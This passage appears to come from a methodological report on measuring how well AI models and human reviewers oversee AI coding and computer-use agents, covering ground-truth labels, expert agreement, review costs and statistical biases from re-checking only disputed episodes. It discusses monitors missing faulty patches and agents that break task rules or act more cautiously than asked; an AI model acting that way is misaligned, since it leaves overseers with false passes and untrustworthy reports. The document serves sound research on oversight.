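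Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight AI models as monitors of coding work, using three kinds of ground truth. They deleted requirements from task documents and asked which behaviours in the code were no longer specified. They altered the behaviour of working code in 500 places, keeping only changes that passed the existing tests but failed a new test written for the purpose. They also took 100 real sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did, and gave the monitor only what had happened before the objection. These sessions involve real work and a user who knew what they wanted, but faults the user never noticed are not labelled.

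| Experiment | Overseers | Ground truth | Checks on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, real episodes | Six AI models | Official tests | No audit reported |
| Xu and colleagues | R4P and other AI models | Official tests | No audit reported |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, trial designs | 12 people | Benchmark answers | Old answers updated, unclear cases settled by one author |
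| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people | Planted defects | Defects known in advance |
| Sun and colleagues | Eight AI models | Deleted requirements, altered code, user objections | Double human review, with agreement on 92% to 94% |

### Labels that say where the fault is

With a pass or fail label, an overseer who rejects a bad patch for a bad reason still gets full credit. Llama's verdicts on the faulty `__isnull` patch, which accepts the integer 1 as if it were True, show how this can happen. Llama accepted the patch in all five votes when shown the patch alone, but rejected it in all five when shown the organised summary. The summary included a relevant warning about how Python compares 0 and 1 with booleans. It also warned that the patch edited test files and that the agent's own tests had not run, and warnings like these appear on correct patches too. The rejection is scored as correct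 whichever warning persuaded Llama.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and a group of subjects that includes law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Most contain long solutions, each labelled as correct or incorrect, with notes on where or why the incorrect ones go wrong. An experimenter can therefore score whether an overseer noticed that a solution was flawed and, separately, whether it found the flaw.

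A model can be good at judging whether a solution is correct without being good at finding the error in it. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. One programming test used only arguments that reached the right conclusion about a piece of code for faulty reasons, so all of them would have counted as correct under a pass or fail label. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of cases, compared with a human expert baseline of 26%.

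The low expert score suggests that more detailed labels are harder to agree on. A Claude model also judged whether each error description matched the expert's, which could favour some writing styles. The datasets contain written solutions, so they don't test whether an overseer can find a mistake in an agent's long record of actions.

In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe how they checked the labels. Two clinicians gave their own answers to 319 medical questions, which were chosen so that GPT-4 would get 80% wrong. On 97 questions neither clinician chose the official answer, and the researchers marked these as unreliable. Either the clinicians or the answer key may have been wrong. Two programmers reviewed each solution to the programming problems, and a computer science lecturer made the final decision on the 32 cases that remained in dispute.

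Labels for agents' work can also give the location of a fault. Sun and colleagues recorded which code or messages supported each finding. Dissanayake and colleagues could trace where each review failed because they knew what the defect was. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so testing a charge with an equal refund would expose the defect, but rerunning the supplied example would not. Across the 71 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant. An official test suite can show which tests failed, but it gives no comparable information about a fault it missed.

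### What checkers make possible

Checkers let experimenters use far more episodes. Xu and colleagues had 1,340 patches to score, while Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had eight finished tasks in their final study. Even with 32 correct patches, the Groundability comparison had a confidence interval more than 30 points wide. An experiment with perfect labels on a handful of episodes may miss an effect that an experiment with hundreds of imperfect labels would detect.

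When the larger Qwen 2.5 model did badly with the official test results, Guo and colleagues ran it again on the whole core set. With the unchecked warnings removed, it rejected 41 of the 53 correct patches both times. Because the verdicts were repeatable, the labels were the same in both runs, and the researchers could rule out an unlucky run.

The labels are also fixed before any overseer acts, so nobody can adjust them to favour a protocol. Expert judgement, by contrast, can change depending on what the expert is told. Partway through the medical project, Recchia and colleagues began telling the clinicians that the AI model did poorly on these questions. One clinician's agreement with the answer key then rose from 46% to 58%, though the questions were different from the earlier ones and the other clinicians' agreement barely changed.

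Rerunning an experiment exactly will not reveal the checker's mistakes, because it reproduces them. But if the patches and verdicts are stored, someone else can correct the labels later. The 32 held-out patches labelled correct in the Groundability study are few enough for engineers to read, and the researchers could then recalculate, without rerunning any model, how often each reviewer rejected good work.

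## Are expert verdicts better, and what do they cost?

Expert verdicts can be more accurate than a checker's, but only if the experts judge the same question the experiment is meant to study and several of them review each episode separately. Replacing checker verdicts with expert ones (*expert re-verification*) would cost roughly $120,000 for 1,000 short coding episodes with three reviewers per episode.

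### METR's maintainer study

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a trial of expert review in March 2026. Four maintainers of projects used in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 had failed.

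The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they would a real contribution, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR did not tell them who or what had written the patches. They could not run the project's tests, so METR told them the patches had passed an automated grader.

METR also included 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, or accepted into their code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as the best score a patch writer could expect and divided each model's merge rate by it. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

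After this adjustment, the models' average merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below their average pass rate on the tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. If p is the average pass rate and m the average unadjusted merge rate, then p − m = 34.9 and p − m/0.68 = 24.2, so p is about 58% and m about 23%. The maintainers therefore accepted about four in ten of the AI patches that had passed, compared with almost seven in ten of the human patches.

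The adjusted gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 29 points, because the sample had only 47 human patches and their true acceptance rate could be between 54% and 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones.

### Fit to merge or functionally correct

The maintainers decided whether a patch was fit to merge, a stricter standard than whether it fixed the bug. They could reject a patch for failing to resolve the issue, breaking other code, being verbose, or ignoring the project's conventions. But if overseers have to judge whether the agent accomplished the task, a pass is the correct verdict for an untidy patch that works.

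The 24-point gap is therefore not an estimate of the false-pass rate. Many of the rejected patches were close to acceptable. When METR counted a patch as good if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

Using merge decisions as ground truth could also distort a comparison between agents. METR found that GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. An overseer who checked only whether the code worked would be marked wrong more often on GPT-5's patches, even if they were always right about whether it worked.

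The 68% acceptance rate for human patches shows that maintainers are also inconsistent, though not that any one person changed their mind. Different people may have approved the original patches, and standards may have shifted since. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they mostly agreed that the work was nearly acceptable. But because a verdict has to be pass or fail, a small disagreement over the last details reverses the label.

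Each patch had only one reviewer, so the study cannot measure how often two maintainers would agree. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. Pytest had a single maintainer in the study, so we can't tell whether its larger gap reflects the project's standards or that person's.

The maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch (a false fail). METR did not choose these patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%. The count also depends on the maintainers' standard, because a maintainer who rejects working patches for being untidy will agree with more of the tests' false fails and so leave them uncounted.

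### How often experts disagree

People who label images have the same difficulty. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation images from scratch by drawing a box around each noticeable object (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026). An earlier team had asked people to accept or reject labels suggested by AI models. Guo compared the two relabellings and found that they agree for 86% of images on whether the original label is right.

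Most of that agreement is about labels that are clearly right. Of the 48,912 images compared, 3,008 have an original label that is wrong according to both relabellings, and 6,850 have one that is wrong according to only one. The overlap is therefore less than a third of all the labels marked wrong in either relabelling. Experimenters would make very different corrections depending on which of the two careful reviews they used.

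Disagreement is greater when experts judge quality. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals, with four scoring each one. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

Researchers outside the discussion agreed 68% of the time with judgements that a researcher made with strong confidence after it. Across all judgements, they agreed 49% of the time, so discussion alone did not help. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts match those labels 77% of the time.

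They also recorded the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work. A second look can correct these mistakes. But asking more people would not settle the 23% of cases that came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, or the 21% that came from different views about what makes research valuable.

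Even one person can give different verdicts on the same item. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), people labelled some images twice and gave a different answer the second time in 17% of cases. Participants who checked their own answers found at most two accidental mistakes per 100 images, so most of the changes probably came from images that were hard to classify.

A high rate of agreement can also be misleading if nearly every verdict is the same. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

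κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and pₑ is the share expected if each reviewer gave the same mix of verdicts at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

In *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark on when AI agents should ask before acting, two reviewers judged 200 agent actions. One marked 197 as correct and three as uncertain. The other marked 192 as correct and eight as incorrect. They agreed on 95.5% of the actions, but chance alone would give 94.6%, so κ is only 0.17. The reviewers disagreed about whether an action counts as correct when the agent does something safer than what was asked. The researchers did not use correctness as a validated measure.

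Agreement is much higher on narrow questions. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems for robots respond to danger, two experts checked each response for specific items such as the source of the risk and the right next action. The table compares this with other reviews. The κ for ImageNet is calculated from the counts above.

| What people judged | Matching verdicts | κ |
|---|---|---|
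| Whether an agent's action was correct (*DelegationBench*) | 95.5% | 0.17 |
| Whether an ImageNet label is right (Guo) | 86% | 0.39 |
| Whether a failed computer-use episode was a real failure, mostly hard cases (Dong and colleagues) | 85.6% | 0.59 |
| Whether a patch that passed SWE-Gym's tests is correct (Zhang and colleagues) | Not given | 0.86 |
| Whether a response contains each required item (*EmbodiSafety*) | Not given | 0.97 to 1.00 |

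The 0.86 for patches is encouraging because an oversight experiment on coding agents would also involve judging patches. But the two reviewers helped write the study, and they judged only 30 patches. The sample also left out the patches on which the AI auditors could not reach a verdict, which are probably the hardest.

Agreement between reviewers gives a rough idea of how often each one is wrong. If two reviewers each give a wrong pass or fail on a share e of episodes, and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on a share 2e(1 − e). The 85.6% agreement on hard computer-use episodes therefore corresponds to an error rate of about 8% per reviewer. A majority of three such reviewers would be wrong on a share 3e² − 2e³, or about 1.7%. If overseers were scored against that majority, a 12-point gain in their accuracy would be measured as 11.6 points.

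Three reviewers help much less when each is unreliable. If each maintainer independently accepts a good patch 68% of the time, a majority of three accepts it 76% of the time. If an ambiguous task misleads them all the same way, their high agreement makes the error hard to notice.

### What 1,000 episodes would cost

Large expert reviews already exist. OpenAI's screening for SWE-bench Verified took 5,097 reviews, with three developers per task. Its 2026 audit took at least 828 reviews, with at least six engineers per task.

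Review times are harder to find. METR asked its maintainers how long each review took, but its write-up gives no figures. Baig and colleagues gave each researcher 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff estimated that an agent's patches that had passed the tests would need an average of 26 minutes' work before they could be merged. Fixing a patch is different from reviewing it, though both require understanding the code, and those patches were for much larger changes than the usual SWE-bench task.

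The estimate for 1,000 episodes uses these assumptions:

- Three people review each episode for 20 minutes each, including the time to read the task and run the code.
- Each reviewer costs $100 an hour. METR paid its maintainers by the hour but does not give the rate.
- Any two reviewers agree on 85.6% of episodes, as in the computer-use audit.
- If the three do not all agree, they discuss the episode for another 20 minutes.

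The 3,000 reviews take 1,000 hours. When three reviewers split over a pass or fail, two of the three pairs disagree, so a 14.4% disagreement rate between pairs means that reviewers split on 3 × 14.4% / 2, or 21.6%, of episodes. Discussing those 216 episodes takes another 216 hours of reviewers' time. The total is 1,216 hours, about 30 weeks of full-time work for one person, and costs $121,600. Recruiting and training the reviewers and setting up the software would cost extra.

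If the discussion always takes as long as a review, the cost rises in proportion to the review time, and longer tasks can raise it steeply. In OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. METR estimated that fixing a passing patch takes about a third as long as the original work, so one case in the table assumes that a review takes a third as long as the task. Another assumes that a review takes as long as the task itself.

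| Type of review | Time per review | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement of a short text | 10 minutes | 608 | $61,000 |
| Short patch | 20 minutes | 1,216 | $122,000 |
| 1.6-hour task, review takes a third as long | 32 minutes | 1,946 | $195,000 |
| One-hour task, review takes as long as the task | 60 minutes | 3,648 | $365,000 |
| 1.6-hour task, review takes as long as the task | 96 minutes | 5,837 | $584,000 |

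Reviewers can sometimes save time by looking only at the final result. But as Dong and colleagues point out, the result can look correct even though the agent broke a rule along the way. For tasks with such rules, someone has to read the record of the run, which gets longer as the task does.

An experimenter who accepts a majority vote can save money without changing any verdict. If the first two reviewers agree, a third cannot change the majority, so only the 144 episodes on which they disagree need a third review. This reduces the number of reviews from 3,000 to 2,144. With no discussions, the cost for short patches falls to about $71,000.

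Reviewers can also work faster when they judge several episodes of the same task, because they only have to learn the task once. METR's maintainers did this, and METR found no sign that having seen a task before made them harsher or more lenient, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

Some reviews produce no usable label, so experimenters who keep only confident verdicts should allow expert time for episodes they will discard. In TASTE, scoring and discussion took a total of about 90 hours for 92 pairs, or about an hour of expert time per pair.

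### AI models as cheaper re-checkers

AI models can do a first review for far less. Zhang and colleagues spent at least $1.30 per task on AI models to audit SWE-Gym's tests, not counting part of the computing bill. At that price, 1,000 reviews would cost $1,300, about 1% of the cost of the human reviews.

At this price, AI models find many real faults. Wang and colleagues had people check 56 serious faults that their AI auditor had reported in benchmark tasks. The reviewers fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. Of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently decided to fix, the auditor found 14, partly matched 3 and missed 4.

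How many faults an AI model finds depends on the evidence it gets. When Wang and colleagues' auditor could read agents' records as well as the task files, the share of tasks on which it reported serious faults rose by 8.5 percentage points. Only 53% of the serious faults it reported with the records had also been rated serious without them. In the computer-use audit, removing the screenshots changed 12 of GPT-5.5's 150 verdicts and 13 of Claude Sonnet's, and both models found fewer false fails.

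Running code is especially useful for doubtful cases. In the SWE-Gym audit, the two AI models reviewed and debated the results of running the tests on alternative fixes for 374 tasks, most of which were chosen because their first ratings conflicted or were unsure. This review cleared 171 of the tasks, or 46%. An auditor who treated every such suspicion as a fault would have rejected many sound tests.

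The models did worse at judging whether a patch was correct. Of 1,854 patches that had passed the tests, Claude labeled 38% as wrong and GPT labeled 59% as wrong (κ = 0.50). If only one model re-checked the patches, the labels of hundreds of episodes would depend on which model was used.

AI judges can miss errors on other material. Guo's two AI judges found wrong labels in 4% of cases on the ImageNet-A photographs, compared with the human annotator's 10%. On TASTE, the best model matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time, and most models did no better than chance. Showing the same two proposals in the opposite order changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

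An AI re-checker may also make the same mistakes as the overseers' assistant if both come from the same model family. Human reviewers who consult a model from that family can pick up those mistakes too, so they should give their verdicts before they see any AI opinion.

It also helps to require evidence that someone else can reproduce, such as a short program that shows the patch breaking something. Zhang and colleagues' two models both judged 656 of the passing patches wrong, and in 484 cases they could demonstrate a fault by running code. Those 484 verdicts don't rest only on the models' opinions, though a person may still have to decide whether the demonstrated behaviour matters.

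### What makes an expert verdict worth more than a checker's

An expert can recognise a correct solution that the checker's author didn't anticipate. But a hurried expert without tests or an agreed standard may be less reliable than the checker, so the quality of expert verdicts depends as much on how the experimenter organises the review as on who does it.

Reviewers need a written standard that separates the questions METR's merge decisions combined. For a coding episode, they could record whether the patch does what the task requires, whether it breaks anything, and whether the code is good enough to merge. The experimenter can use only the first two answers as ground truth. The standard should also cover how to judge episodes where the task is ambiguous or the agent chooses a safer action.

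Some gaps in a standard appear only when people try to use it. Volkov and colleagues argue that nobody can relabel a collection as large as ImageNet in a single pass, because annotators discover problems with the definitions as they work. Dong and colleagues used eight episodes to refine their written instructions and left those episodes out of the results.

Reviewers should not know the checker's verdict, the overseers' verdicts or which protocol the overseers used. METR hid who wrote the patches but told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made the maintainers more lenient. Background information can also affect verdicts. In the medical project by Recchia and colleagues, a clinician agreed with the answer key more often after learning that the AI model did poorly on the questions.

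Experts also need access to the environment the agent worked in. To judge a patch, they need to run the code, including the official tests if they can do so without first seeing the original verdict. To judge a computer-use episode, they need the screenshots and, ideally, the final state of the machine. Without this access, an expert may have less evidence than the checker had.

At least two people should review each episode separately before they discuss it. Independent reviews reveal misreadings and let the experimenter measure disagreement. The experimenter should calculate agreement from these first verdicts, as *EmbodiSafety* does, because reviewers will agree after they have settled their differences.

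Researchers should fix a rule for settling disagreements before the reviews begin, and choose one that suits the purpose of the reviews. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI let any one reviewer reject a task. That is a cautious way to build a clean benchmark, but a poor way to decide whether an episode passed, because if each reviewer wrongly rejects 8% of good episodes, at least one of three will reject about 22% of them. A majority vote avoids most of these errors, and a discussion can correct a misreading. If the task has two reasonable meanings, reviewers should be able to record the episode as unclear.

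## Is it enough to re-check the disputed episodes?

Having experts review only the episodes on which the overseer and the checker disagree is cheaper than having them review every episode, but it does not give the overseer's true accuracy. The experts never see the episodes on which the overseer and the checker made the same mistake. They can, however, measure the exact difference in accuracy between two protocols by reviewing every episode on which the protocols led to different verdicts.

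### How the score changes

Suppose a checker is wrong on 100 of 1,000 episodes and an overseer is right on 800. If their mistakes are unrelated, the overseer is right on 80 of the 100 episodes the checker gets wrong, and on 720 of the other 900. The overseer agrees with the checker on those 720 and on the 20 that both get wrong, so raw agreement is 74%.

The overseer and the checker disagree on the remaining 260 episodes. Experts who never make mistakes re-check these and agree with the overseer on 80. The experimenter adds these 80 to the 740 agreed episodes and reports an accuracy of 82%, which is two points too high because the 20 shared mistakes were never re-checked and so count as correct.

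The error grows if the overseer tends to make the same mistakes as the checker. In the right-hand column below, the overseer is still right on 800 episodes, but on only 40 of the 100 that the checker gets wrong.

| | Unrelated mistakes | 60 shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 760 |
| Only the overseer right | 80 | 40 |
| Only the checker right | 180 | 140 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 60 |
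| Raw agreement with the checker | 74% | 82% |
| Score after experts settle the disputes | 82% | 86% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 80% |

After the review, the overseer is scored as correct on every episode except those on which only the checker was right. If A is the overseer's true accuracy and c is the share of episodes on which both are wrong, the score is A + c, so it always overstates the overseer's accuracy by c.

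Expert review can even make the estimate worse. With 60 shared mistakes, raw agreement is two points too high, but the score after review is six points too high. Review makes the estimate worse whenever the overseer shares more than a third, but not all, of the checker's mistakes.

The same bias can make one protocol look better than another when both are equally accurate. Suppose the left-hand column describes people working alone and the right-hand column people with an AI assistant that makes many of the checker's mistakes. Both groups are right 80% of the time. If the experimenter separately settles each group's disputes with the checker, the assisted group appears to be four points better. Raw agreement with the checker would have shown an eight-point gain, so the review removes only half of the error.

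### Why medical statisticians advise against it

Medical researchers call this design *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*. As *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* explains, a new test may detect infections that the established reference test misses, and a simple comparison would count those as false alarms. Researchers therefore run a further test on the disputed specimens, reclassify the patients whose infections it confirms, and recalculate the new test's accuracy.

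The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for companies seeking approval from the US medical regulator, advises against this recalculation. In its example, 220 people take a new test and an established but imperfect one. The tests agree on 211 people (95.9%). A perfect reference test then matches the new test for eight of the other nine, so the revised agreement is 219 out of 220, or 99.5%.

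But both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed, and the revised figure is too high because it counts those seven as correct. The new test was actually right about 212 of the 220 people, or 96.4%.

The FDA objects that researchers who revise the results this way assume without evidence that when two tests agree, both are right. The revised figure also has no clear meaning, because it measures agreement with the perfect test for some people and with the imperfect test for the rest. And the new test's results help decide which people the researchers re-examine, which the FDA says contradicts good science.

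The revision can also only raise the agreement, because it can turn disputed results into agreed ones but never the reverse. The FDA points out that even tossing a coin to settle the disputes would improve the score. In the example with 1,000 episodes and unrelated mistakes, a coin would settle about 130 of the 260 disputes in the overseer's favor, for a score of 87%, which is five points higher than the score from perfect experts.

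Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, also found that the bias is usually positive. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of 209 articles, report that researchers typically recommend against the method because its estimates are biased. Some newer versions also re-test a sample of the agreed cases, but the reviewers say it is still unclear whether this removes enough of the bias.

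The size of the bias depends on the situation. *Evaluation of Bias* found that it was small for specificity, the share of uninfected people whom a test clears. Estimates of sensitivity, the share of infected people whom a test detects, depended much more on the study's conditions. In an oversight experiment, the bias would be negligible if the checker and the overseer almost never made the same mistake, but an experimenter who reviews only the disputes cannot check whether that is true.

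Some researchers use the method anyway. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay* evaluates a test for *Chlamydophila pneumoniae* and another bacterium that can cause pneumonia. The test disagreed with the reference on three of 58 results for *C. pneumoniae*, with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96%. Both rose to 100% after the researchers re-tested the disputed specimens. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* also reports better agreement after further tests on disputed results, although 34 of the 62 disputes remained unresolved.

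*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* follows a sounder practice. Its researchers investigated the disputed results and published their findings, but left the original accuracy figures unchanged. An oversight experimenter could likewise report the raw agreement with the checker and, separately, how many disputes the experts decided for and against the checker.

### When experts review only passes or only fails

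Some audits select episodes by the checker's verdict alone. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed, so most of their possible corrections would lower an agent's score. The computer-use audit by Dong and colleagues covered only episodes marked as fails, so its corrections could only raise scores.

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, also reviewed only failed runs. They ran GPT-5.5 in four configurations on 165 web tasks and examined every run that the checker had failed. The review added 9 to 14 successes per configuration, which raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. In the best configuration, successes rose from 51 to 63 (38.2% of the tasks).

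The 51 original passes did not get the same review. In the AgentRewardBench study, experts disagreed with about 16% of the checkers' passes on web tasks. If that rate applied here, about eight of the 51 would be false, and the true score would be 55 successes, or 33.3%. More than half of the apparent correction would disappear.

If experts review only the episodes that the checker failed, the remaining errors are all false passes. An overseer who correctly judges one of these episodes a failure will be marked wrong, so the experiment will give too little credit to a protocol that helps people spot hidden failures. If experts review only the passes, the remaining errors are all false fails, and overseers will be marked wrong for recognising good work that the checker rejected.

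Leaving out the unreviewed episodes causes what medical researchers call *verification bias*. Pavlou and colleagues describe what happens when only people with a positive result on a new test get the definitive test. The cases the new test missed stay hidden, so its sensitivity looks too high. Most of the healthy people it correctly cleared also drop out of the calculation, so its specificity looks too low.

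### Correcting for the episodes nobody reviewed

The standard correction for verification bias comes from the statisticians Begg and Greenes. It uses the reviewed cases in each group to estimate how many of the unreviewed cases in that group have the disease. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

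- The scan is abnormal for 100 patients. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50.
- The scan is normal for 400 patients. Of these, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was negative for 35 of the 60 patients without cancer, a specificity of 58%.

But doctors took biopsies from three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. The correction scales each group up to its full size. Two thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, or about 67, would have cancer, as would one eighth of the 400 with normal scans, or 50. The scan detected about 67 of these 117 cancers, so its sensitivity is only 57%. Its specificity rises to 91%. The uncorrected figures made the scan look good at finding cancer and poor at clearing healthy people,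 when the opposite was true.

For an overseer, a rejected episode corresponds to an abnormal scan. Let N₁ be the number of episodes the overseer rejects and p₁ the share of reviewed rejections that experts find to be real failures. Let N₂ be the number of episodes the overseer accepts and p₂ the share of reviewed acceptances that turn out to be failures. Then

corrected catch rate = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂)

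The weak point is p₂, because the overseer usually accepts many more episodes than it rejects. Each failure that experts find in the few accepted episodes they review therefore stands for many they didn't see. In the cancer example, each cancer found among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans stands for ten. The table shows how the corrected sensitivity changes with the number found.

| Cancers found among 40 patients with normal scans | Corrected sensitivity |
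|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

A change in one patient out of 500 can move the result by more than ten points, and finding two cancers instead of five could easily happen by chance. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. It had found no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%. By contrast, the result was stable in a heart-disease study that had found 32 missed cases. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

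Cronin and Vickers then simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. They measured the test's accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher result than a randomly chosen healthy one. The true value was 0.75, and guessing would give 0.5. They varied who got the definitive test, applied the correction, and repeated the process 2,000 times.

| Share of people verified | Who got the definitive test | Middle 95% of estimates | 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value |
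|---|---|---|---|
| All | Everyone | 0.728 to 0.774 | 95% |
| 60% | Mostly people with high results | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
| 10% | Mostly people with high results | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 10% | A fairly even spread | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60% | Almost nobody with low results | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

Verifying a fairly even spread of 10% of people gave better estimates than verifying 60% but leaving out almost everyone with a low result. An experimenter who concentrates on suspicious episodes could therefore review six times as many episodes and learn less about the overseer's accuracy.

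The correction also requires that, within each group, the reviewed cases resemble the unreviewed ones. If experts choose to review the accepted episodes that look odd, p₂ will be too high for the rest. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans et al., 2022) therefore repeats the advice that researchers should verify a random selection of people with negative test results.

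In a prostate cancer study, 403 men had three screening tests, and doctors offered a biopsy to those with at least one positive result. Only one of the 221 men with three negative results had a biopsy. He had it because software had flagged his MRI scan. The Begg and Greenes formula applies his result to the other 220, so it could only estimate that none or all of them had cancer. He was also unusual in that group, because the software had given doctors a reason to suspect cancer.

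### Comparing two protocols

The experimenter needs far less information to compare two protocols, provided that overseers judge the same episodes under both. Episodes that get the same verdict under both protocols cancel out of the comparison, and on each of the others exactly one of the two verdicts is right. The gain is therefore

gain = (n₂ − n₁) / N

Here N is the number of episodes, n₂ is the number that only the overseer with the new protocol gets right, and n₁ is the number that only the overseer with the old protocol gets right. If the experts review every episode on which the two overseers disagree, and judge them all correctly, the result is exact for those N episodes.

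For example, suppose the protocols lead to different verdicts on 200 of 1,000 episodes, and experts find that the new protocol was right on 160 and the old one on 40. The new protocol is then 12 percentage points more accurate. At an estimated $122 per short coding episode, reviewing only the disputed episodes would cost about $24,000, compared with $122,000 for all 1,000. A smaller study with 100 episodes would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size and would need only about 20 expert reviews.

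This design does not use the checker's verdicts, so errors in them cannot affect the result. The disagreements are also visible as soon as the overseers finish, so the experimenter knows before hiring any experts which episodes need review.

The experimenter can get the same answer by reviewing every episode on which either overseer disagrees with the checker, then scoring both overseers against the corrected verdicts. When the overseers disagree with each other, one of them must disagree with the checker, so this review includes every episode that affects the gain. The false gain of four points in the earlier example arises only if the experimenter corrects a verdict for one protocol but not for the other. This review takes more work, though, because experts also have to check episodes on which both overseers contradict the checker.

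The FDA's example with 220 people fits the formula. Where the two tests disagreed, the new test was right about eight people and the established test about one, a difference of seven people, or 3.2 percentage points. Across all 220 people, the new test was right about 212 and the established test about 205, which is also a difference of seven.

The guidance makes a more cautious claim, that settling disputes can show which test is right more often but not how much more often. This is true of sensitivity and specificity, because nobody knows how many of the people on whom the tests agree are ill. It also holds when the result is applied to a different population. But the difference in overall accuracy within the study depends only on the disputes and the total of 220 people.

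Re-checking only the disputed episodes can show the difference in accuracy between the overseer and the checker, even though it cannot give the overseer's accuracy. When their mistakes were unrelated, the overseer was right in 80 disputes and the checker in 180. When they shared 60 mistakes, the overseer was right in 40 and the checker in 140. The difference is 100 episodes in both cases, which correctly shows that the overseer is ten points less accurate than the checker.

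This method could also show how much the official test results improved GPT-4.1's true accuracy in the Groundability study, where its perfect score was circular. GPT-4.1's verdicts with the test results differed from its verdicts with only the organised summary on about 48 of the 122 episodes, if "uncertain" counts as accepting the patch. Engineers would need to read only those 48 patches. The improvement is 39 points by the official labels, but it would be 28 points if the engineers overturned seven of the 48 labels.

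### Catch rates and false alarms

Overall accuracy can hide the fact that a protocol makes overseers too suspicious. Reviewing the disagreements also shows how many more failures the new protocol catches and how many more successful episodes it wrongly rejects. Suppose half of 1,000 episodes succeeded, and a new protocol leads overseers to catch 50 more failures but reject 60 more successes. The experts would find ten fewer correct verdicts, a loss of one percentage point. If SWE-Bench Pro's checker were used as ground truth instead, the same protocol would appear to raise accuracy by about one point, under one reading of the checker's reported error rates.

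Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, describe this trade-off with the ratio of extra false alarms to extra cases found, which is 1.2 here. They warn that the ratio applies only to the population studied, because it depends on how common the disease is. If only a fifth of the episodes had failed and the protocol changed the two rates by the same amounts, overseers would catch 20 more failures and reject 96 more successes, a ratio of 4.8.

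To compare catch rates as a ratio, experts have to review more than the disputed episodes. Chock and colleagues describe a design in which everyone takes two screening tests and anyone who is positive on either gets the definitive test. This gives an unbiased estimate of the ratio between the two tests' catch rates, because the unknown total number of cases cancels out. In an oversight experiment, the experts would review every episode that either overseer rejects. If one overseer caught 90 failures and the other 60, the experts would know that the first caught 1.5 times as many. They still could not calculate either catch rate, because they would not know whether 100 or 300 episodes had failed.

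### Limits of reviewing only the disagreements

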